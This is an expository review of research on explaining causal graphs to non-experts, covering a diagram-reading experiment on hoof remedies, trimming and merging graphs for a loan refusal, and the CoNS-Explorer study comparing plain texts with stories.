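| Hidden side effect | 1.1 (7) | 3.9 (16) | 4.0 (12) | 3.7 (11) | 3.1 (3) |
| Indirect | −0.4 (2) | 3.4 (1) | 3.5 (5) | 3.5 (9) | 3.3 (11) |
| Unrelated | −0.4 (2) | −0.3 (0) | −0.4 (0) | −0.3 (0) | −0.6 (0) |
| Counterproductive | −1.6 (3) | −4.6 (0) | −4.7 (0) | −4.4 (0) | −3.7 (0) |

The effect of information on the ratings differed strongly between remedies (F(6.7, 307.8) = 27.7, p < 0.001). The simplest diagram, a single line, was enough for people to separate the helpful remedies from the useless and harmful ones, and further information changed the ratings little.

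Once people knew the effect, more detail did not significantly change their ratings of indirect or symptom remedies (p > 0.9). Müller had expected it to raise the former and lower the latter. With only the effect shown, people rated indirect remedies lower than the other three helpful kinds (p < 0.02), but with the full chain this difference was no longer significant. The gap narrowed mainly because ratings of direct remedies fell, from 4.0 with the simplest diagram to 3.5 with the large graph (p = 0.019). People may have felt overwhelmed, or the other influences in the graph may have made any single remedy seem weaker.

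The choices give more support to detailed diagrams. Only one person chose an indirect remedy when shown just its effect, compared with 11 when shown the large graph. But with the large graph, 22 of the 47 still preferred to treat the symptom, slightly more than the 18 with the simplest diagram. Müller did not test these differences for significance.

The preference for quick fixes was also less widespread than it appears from the votes for individual remedies. Three of the remedies treated a cause, so people who wanted to treat a cause split their votes among them. Together, these three got 29 votes with the simplest diagram and 25 with each of the more detailed ones, a small majority each time.

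Some participants may have chosen the symptom remedy for sensible reasons. The problem description said there was thrush, but they had to assume that this hoof also had the overgrowth shown in the diagram. Disinfecting thrush may also be necessary regardless of other treatment. Others seem to have read the diagrams superficially. Some told Müller that they mainly checked whether a line meant help or harm, or that they preferred remedies with only one step. A few were surprised afterwards that they hadn't noticed they were treating symptoms.

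The instructions did not mention the difference between symptoms and causes, so people apparently had to work out for themselves that the thrush would return. Noting how long each remedy lasts might have changed more people's minds than adding ten more nodes to the diagram.

In both Daniel's question and the hoof problems, more people chose to act at the start of a chain when they saw one. This was probably the weaker choice for Daniel, but for the horses it was at least as good as the direct remedy. Showing a chain can therefore change people's decisions without helping them judge which end of it to act on.

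### Trimming the loan graph

Unlike Jane's advisers, a bank explaining a loan refusal can calculate which changes would get the applicant the loan. It can then show only those changes in the graph, or highlight them. Outcome-Explorer similarly blurs arrows that no longer matter, in graphs of up to about seven variables.

Suppose the applicant asks what would happen if she repaid some of her debt. She could get the money by selling her car, which she drives to work. A fuller version of her graph has seven arrows, and a version trimmed to her question has three:

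| Arrow | In the trimmed graph? | What the reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt → points | Yes | – |
| Debt → credit score | Yes | – |
| Credit score → points | Yes | – |
| Missed payments → credit score | No | Nothing she needs for this question |
| Income → debt | No | The reason people with small debts tend to earn more |
| Income → points | No | The other half of the confounding by income |
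| Car → income | No | A side effect of selling the car |

The trimmed graph is much easier to read, and all three of its arrows are correct. It can still lead to two mistakes.

The bank can overestimate the effect of debt if it removes income from the graph before estimating that effect from past applications. Suppose applicants who owe 1,000 less also earn 1,000 more on average. The bank will then find 1.7 extra points for each 1,000 less debt, but only 1.2 of these come from the debt and 0.5 come from income. The applicant has 40 points and needs 50, so repaying 6,000 seems to be enough, but it brings her only to 47.2 and the bank refuses her again. An analyst who kept income in the graph would have told her to repay 9,000, which brings her to 50.8.

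The other mistake can happen even with the right numbers. If she sells her car to repay the 9,000 and then earns 4,000 less because she can't get to work as easily, she loses 2 points and ends up with 48.8.

The bank can avoid the first mistake by doing its calculations on the full graph and trimming only the display. To avoid the second, it has to keep the side effects of anything the applicant might do in the display, as well as the paths from debt to approval.

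### Merging instead of deleting

In *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)*, Zeng, Markakis and colleagues (2025) explain why deleting arrows is generally risky. An arrow in a causal graph means only that one variable may affect another, but a missing arrow rules out a direct effect. Deleting an arrow therefore adds an assumption that may be false, while adding an arrow usually just removes an assumption, provided it doesn't create a loop.

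One example is a graph of 12 variables that affect the speed of a cloud database. To check it fully, an expert would have to consider 66 pairs of variables. One variable, the query's template, affects both whether the system can reuse a stored result and how long the query takes. Anyone who removed it to simplify the graph could misjudge how much time the stored results save.

Zeng and colleagues instead merge variables, repeatedly combining the two nodes whose merger amounts to adding the fewest arrows, until the graph is small enough. In the example, this leaves five nodes and keeps the information needed to account for the confounder. Analysts can use the smaller graph directly to decide which variables to adjust for, although they may adjust for more than necessary.

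A merged graph that suits an analyst may not suit an applicant. If the bank merged debt, income and credit score into one node called "finances", the graph would still be accurate, but the applicant would no longer learn what to change. Merging works better for variables the applicant can't act on, or for steps within a chain.

Highlighting avoids this problem by keeping every node visible. The applicant could follow the orange path from debt to approval and still see that her car affects her income, though she might ignore everything that isn't orange.

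Her own knowledge can protect her from some omissions. She knows how she gets to work, so she may think of the car even if the graph leaves it out, just as people noticed when a diagram about grey hair did not mention ageing. But her knowledge does not protect her from an inflated estimate of what repayment will do. Similarly, the people in Müller's experiment could not rely on their own knowledge to spot the hidden side effect. With the simplest diagram, 16 of the 47 chose the remedy with that side effect as the best, more than chose the harmless direct one.

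## CoNS-Explorer: what words add to a causal graph

Words can explain why one variable affects the next, while trimming and highlighting only help readers find the relevant part of a graph. In the experiments about Jane's weight and James's savings, people got either a diagram or a text, never both, so the results don't show how the two work together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) built CoNS-Explorer, a program that puts a causal graph next to two kinds of text, a direct statement of the facts and a story. In September 2026, they tested which text helped people more, and then watched other people use the graph and both texts freely.

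### One list of facts, two texts

A story about a causal graph can easily differ from a plain statement in its facts as well as its style, because the writer may add a cause or drop a number. To prevent this, CoNS-Explorer keeps the calculations away from the language model that writes the texts:

1. The program checks that the causal model has no loops and that its units and values make sense.
2. It sets a variable to a new value and recalculates only the variables that depend on it.
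3. It writes the arrows, their directions, the old and new values and the model's limits into a single list, the fact ledger.
4. A language model turns the ledger into a direct text or a story. It can read the ledger but not change it.
5. Automatic rules look for wrong names, numbers or directions, missing facts and unsupported causal claims.
6. Researchers check that the text reads naturally and that nobody could mistake the fictional setting for a promise about the real world.

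A direct text describes variables and how they affect each other. A story needs a clearly fictional character, a practical goal, a starting situation, an event that triggers a change, and a series of changes that follows the graph's arrows.

One of the program's models is about nitrogen fertiliser and rice. Rice with a larger leaf area is more likely to lodge, which means that the plants fall over. Texts that follow the rules might describe this as follows:

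- **Direct:** More nitrogen increases the leaf area. A larger leaf area increases the lodging rate. These relations hold within this teaching model.
- **Story:** Mei, an invented farmer, wants a bigger harvest from a field where most of the rice stands upright. She spreads more nitrogen than last year. The leaves grow larger, and then more of the plants fall over. Mei's field follows a teaching model, and a real field may behave differently.

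Both texts contain the same two arrows. If a storm knocked Mei's rice over, the story would break the rules, because the ledger contains no storm. But even a story that follows the rules changes more than the tone, because it puts the events in order and gives the reader a reason to care about the last one. Deng and colleagues accept this and compare the texts as wholes. They also kept the two texts in each pair within 10% of each other in length.

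For free exploration, the program prepares its texts in advance, so users never see text that the language model generates on the spot. Each adjustable variable has five fixed settings plus its natural state, so a model with k such variables has 6ᵏ scenarios. The three models that people could explore had 288 scenarios in total.

### Holding self-study fixed

The experiment had 240 online participants, all fluent readers of Chinese who knew roughly what it means to control for a variable. Deng and colleagues randomly gave half of them direct texts and the other half stories. Everyone saw the same graphs, numbers and questions.

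One graph was about private tutoring and test scores, and the program raised tutoring from 5.23 to 10 hours a week. The other was about a central bank that raises its interest rate from 2.73% to 5.40%. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each:

| Kind of question | Tutoring | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Why does more tutoring go with lower scores overall, but with higher scores among students who started at the same level? | Why do high interest rates and high inflation occur together? |
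| Selection | What goes wrong if an analyst looks only at the students with the highest final scores? | What goes wrong if an analyst looks only at years with high interest rates? |
| Total effect | What happens to the estimated effect of tutoring if self-study is held fixed? | Which variables should an analyst adjust for to find the total effect of a rate rise? |

The questions about total effects concern mediators. In the graph, tutoring affects the final score directly and through the mediators self-study, sleep and test anxiety. Ignoring sleep and test anxiety, suppose each weekly hour of tutoring adds 2 points directly but takes half an hour away from self-study, which lowers the score by 0.5 points. The total effect is 1.5 points. An analyst who compares only students with equal amounts of self-study will find 2 points, because that comparison excludes the loss from reduced self-study.

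That number is correct, but for a different question. Parents deciding whether to pay for tutoring need the 1.5, since their child will probably study less on their own. In the loan example, holding the credit score fixed would similarly hide most of what the applicant gains by repaying debt.

By contrast, the analyst should adjust for the student's earlier test score, because it is a confounder that affects both how much tutoring the student gets and how well the student does later. Self-study and the earlier score both have arrows that lead to the final score. To tell them apart, a reader has to notice that one arrow goes from tutoring to self-study and another goes from the earlier score to tutoring.

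### Why two analyses disagreed

People who read the stories answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for the direct texts. The difference amounts to about 26 of the 720 answers in each group. Whether it counts as reliable depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Story compared with direct text | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned main analysis | Odds ratio 1.55 (95% interval 0.34 to 7.10) | No |
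| Secondary analysis | Odds ratio 1.89 (95% interval 1.02 to 3.48) | Yes, narrowly |
| Average total score out of 6 | 5.49 and 5.28 (p = 0.211) | No |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean the two texts worked equally well. The estimate from the planned analysis is so uncertain that someone who would get 88% right with the direct text might get anywhere from 71% to 98% right with the story.

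The planned analysis was a mixed model:

log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × story + γⱼ + uᵢ

Here "story" is 1 for people who read the stories and 0 for the others, γⱼ is how easy question j is, and uᵢ is how able person i is. β₁ is the effect of the story, and e^β₁ is the odds ratio. The model estimates how much a story would improve the odds for a person of a given ability.

This was hard to estimate because 184 participants (76.7%) got all six questions right. A perfect score shows only that a person was able enough to answer every question, not how able they were. Each person also read only one kind of text, so the model couldn't be used to compare the same person's answers with and without a story, or to rule out that the story group simply had abler people.

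The secondary analysis, a generalised estimating equation, compares the average accuracy of the two groups without estimating anyone's ability. It allows for the fact that answers from the same person tend to be alike. The two odds ratios therefore measure different things and can differ even when both calculations are correct.

The evidence that stories help is weaker than Deng and colleagues suggest when they read the results together as showing a small benefit. The mixed model, which they had chosen as their only confirmatory test, showed no reliable effect. The comparison of total scores showed no significant difference either, even though, like the secondary analysis, it does not account for individual ability.

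The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from stories, because most of the questions were easy. On four of the six, at least 90% of people answered correctly. Even a text that prevented every mistake would have beaten the direct text by only 12 percentage points. Harder questions might have shown whether stories help.

### Where the story helped

Most of the difference came from the two questions about total effects. In the secondary analysis, the story raised accuracy on these by 9.08 points (95% interval 3.06 to 15.10), or roughly 22 of the 26 extra right answers. In the mixed model, the estimated odds of a right answer on these questions were also higher with the story, but not significantly (odds ratio 6.82, p = 0.166 after correction for testing three kinds of question). In both analyses, the effect of the story did vary with the kind of question.

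Deng and colleagues suggest that a story helps here because it keeps the events in sequence. If readers remember that tutoring goes up, then self-study changes, and then the score changes, they can work out what gets lost when self-study stays fixed. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two questions, and a single well-placed phrase in a story could have helped readers with one of them. The researchers propose an experiment that varies the sequence of events separately from the characters and setting. If sequence is what matters, a direct text in the right order might work just as well as a story about a farmer or a student.

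The stories had a clearer effect on participants' sense of being in the situation, which they rated 5.77 on a seven-point scale with the story and 5.22 with the direct text. Ratings of vividness, mental simulation, absorption in the text and mental effort did not differ reliably. Trust in the model was slightly lower with the story, at 5.57 compared with 5.73, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The lack of a rise in trust is mildly reassuring, because a story could make a model more believable without making it any clearer.

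### Twenty-four people choose for themselves

In the second study, Deng and colleagues gave 24 new participants the graph, the direct text and the story together. None had more than introductory knowledge of causal inference, statistics or data analysis. They worked on six tasks about tutoring, rice and supply chains in sessions of about 40 minutes. They could change the values of some variables, see which others changed, and open either text at any time. The researchers then asked participants why they had switched between displays.

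| What people did or said | People out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Took their bearings from the graph, its values or its controls | 24 |
| Used the story for context or mechanisms, or said it was valuable for this | 23 |
| Found texts too long, repetitive or technical | 22 |
| Turned to the direct text for precise checks | 20 |
| Raised competing paths or the need to hold variables fixed | 17 |
| Linked their choice of display to how well they knew the subject | 15 |
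| Checked a judgement against another display, their experience or outside evidence | 14 |
| Found that the story added distracting or irrelevant detail | 7 |

These counts mix behaviour with opinion. The 23 people in the second row, for instance, include some who only said a story could help. The paper also doesn't relate people's habits to their accuracy, so the popular ways of using the program did not necessarily make people more accurate.

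The graph's most obvious gap was that its arrows had no signs. One participant said, "I don't know whether this arrow has a positive or negative effect," and went to the text to find out. Text can fill this gap, but a better graph could too. The diagrams about Jane's weight had a plus or minus on every arrow, and CausalChat shows the sign with colour. With either of those, some of the 20 people who turned to the direct text might not have needed it.

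Mechanisms are harder to explain with symbols. One participant did not understand why leaf area was related to lodging until they read the story. The same person later complained that "the story context is too strong" and that it brought in unnecessary information. A story may therefore be most useful when a reader first meets an unfamiliar link, and become a burden after that. Another participant found the story insufficient for the supply-chain task and needed the summary in the direct text to confirm how the variables changed.

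Neither text fully met the need that 17 people raised. In the rice model, more nitrogen affects the yield through several paths, some helpful and some harmful, and the arrows don't show whether the overall effect is good or bad. One participant wanted to know how factor A would affect factor B if everything else stayed the same. Another asked for a line chart of a single variable. Other programs already offer both. Outcome-Explorer lets users hold variables fixed, and ceteris-paribus profiles are single-variable line charts.

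Asked about an ideal explanation, 21 of the 24 participants preferred one that appeared in layers, on demand or as the situation changed. Many wanted a graph or a short conclusion first and details only if they got stuck. That would reduce the reading, but it depends on people noticing that they are stuck. In the familiar tutoring tasks, participants relied more on the graph and on what they already knew. In earlier experiments, people often made mistakes with causal diagrams on familiar subjects, so some readers may skip the text when they need it.

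### Graphs with and without words

Everyone in both studies had a graph, so we can't tell from the results whether the graph itself helped. Everyone in the experiment also had a text, so it compared two ways of adding words but had no group without words. *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) did include people who got no text. It showed people either causal graphs or Hasse diagrams, which show how each variable changes from one time step to the next. Some people saw only the graph or diagram, while others also got a written account of either each step or the whole period.

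The variables had letters instead of names, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The 134 people in the analysis each answered 24 questions with four options, such as which variable had changed the most or what had caused a change. They answered 51.6% correctly overall. For both kinds of diagram, the groups with text did better than those without it, and people with a causal graph and a step-by-step text did best of all. Each graph covered two questions, and people with text took an average of 23.6 seconds longer per graph.

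Part of this benefit probably came from extra information in the texts. A causal graph doesn't directly show when each variable rose or fell, so readers have to work it out by following the arrows. The texts described these changes and helped most with questions about influence and change over time, where readers could sometimes look up the answer instead of reasoning from the graph.

Choudhry and colleagues found that adding text improved accuracy less for graphs with 9 to 12 variables than for smaller ones, and that people rated the text as less useful for these graphs than for the simplest ones. These results count against their expectation that text becomes more useful as graphs grow. A text about a large graph has more to cover, so it can become as hard to search as the graph.

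### From teaching models to AI decisions

The graphs in CoNS-Explorer are teaching models, which the researchers reviewed for that purpose but did not estimate from real data. None of them explains an AI's decision. For such a decision, the ledger would be the weak point, because the program can check that a text matches the graph but not that the graph matches the AI. If the bank's graph contained a false arrow from job history to approval, both the direct text and the story would repeat it and still match the graph, and the story might make it easier to believe.

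*Can AI Help Explain AI?* is closer to real AI explanations, because it added words to SHAP charts, heat maps and similar displays. A language model generated a written explanation from an image of each display and some background information. Participants rated the displays with and without these texts. Adding the texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such displays gained the most. But none of the displays was a causal graph, and the study measured only ratings.

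An experiment published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* did measure comprehension, though its words replaced a picture rather than accompanying one. It compared feature scores, if-then rules and counterfactuals as explanations for AI predictions about obesity and reoffending, showing each as either coloured bars or a list of short statements. Participants had to pick out the inputs the AI had used, and they also rated their confidence in their own predictions before and after seeing the AI's.

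The type of explanation mattered more for comprehension than its form. For obesity, people given rules were best at identifying the inputs, while people given counterfactuals did about as badly as those given no explanation. Counterfactuals were at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because they name only the inputs that would have to change, so readers have to guess about the rest. The form mainly affected confidence, which rose more with the bars than with the statements, again only for obesity. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they identified the inputs.

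Replacing words with a picture can therefore make people more confident in a prediction without helping them see what it was based on. This result comes from bars and may not apply to causal graphs, and replacing text with argument maps had mixed effects in Wang and colleagues' study. The bank could test this fairly by giving some applicants only the graph, some only the text and some both, then asking them all how much debt they would have to repay to get the loan.
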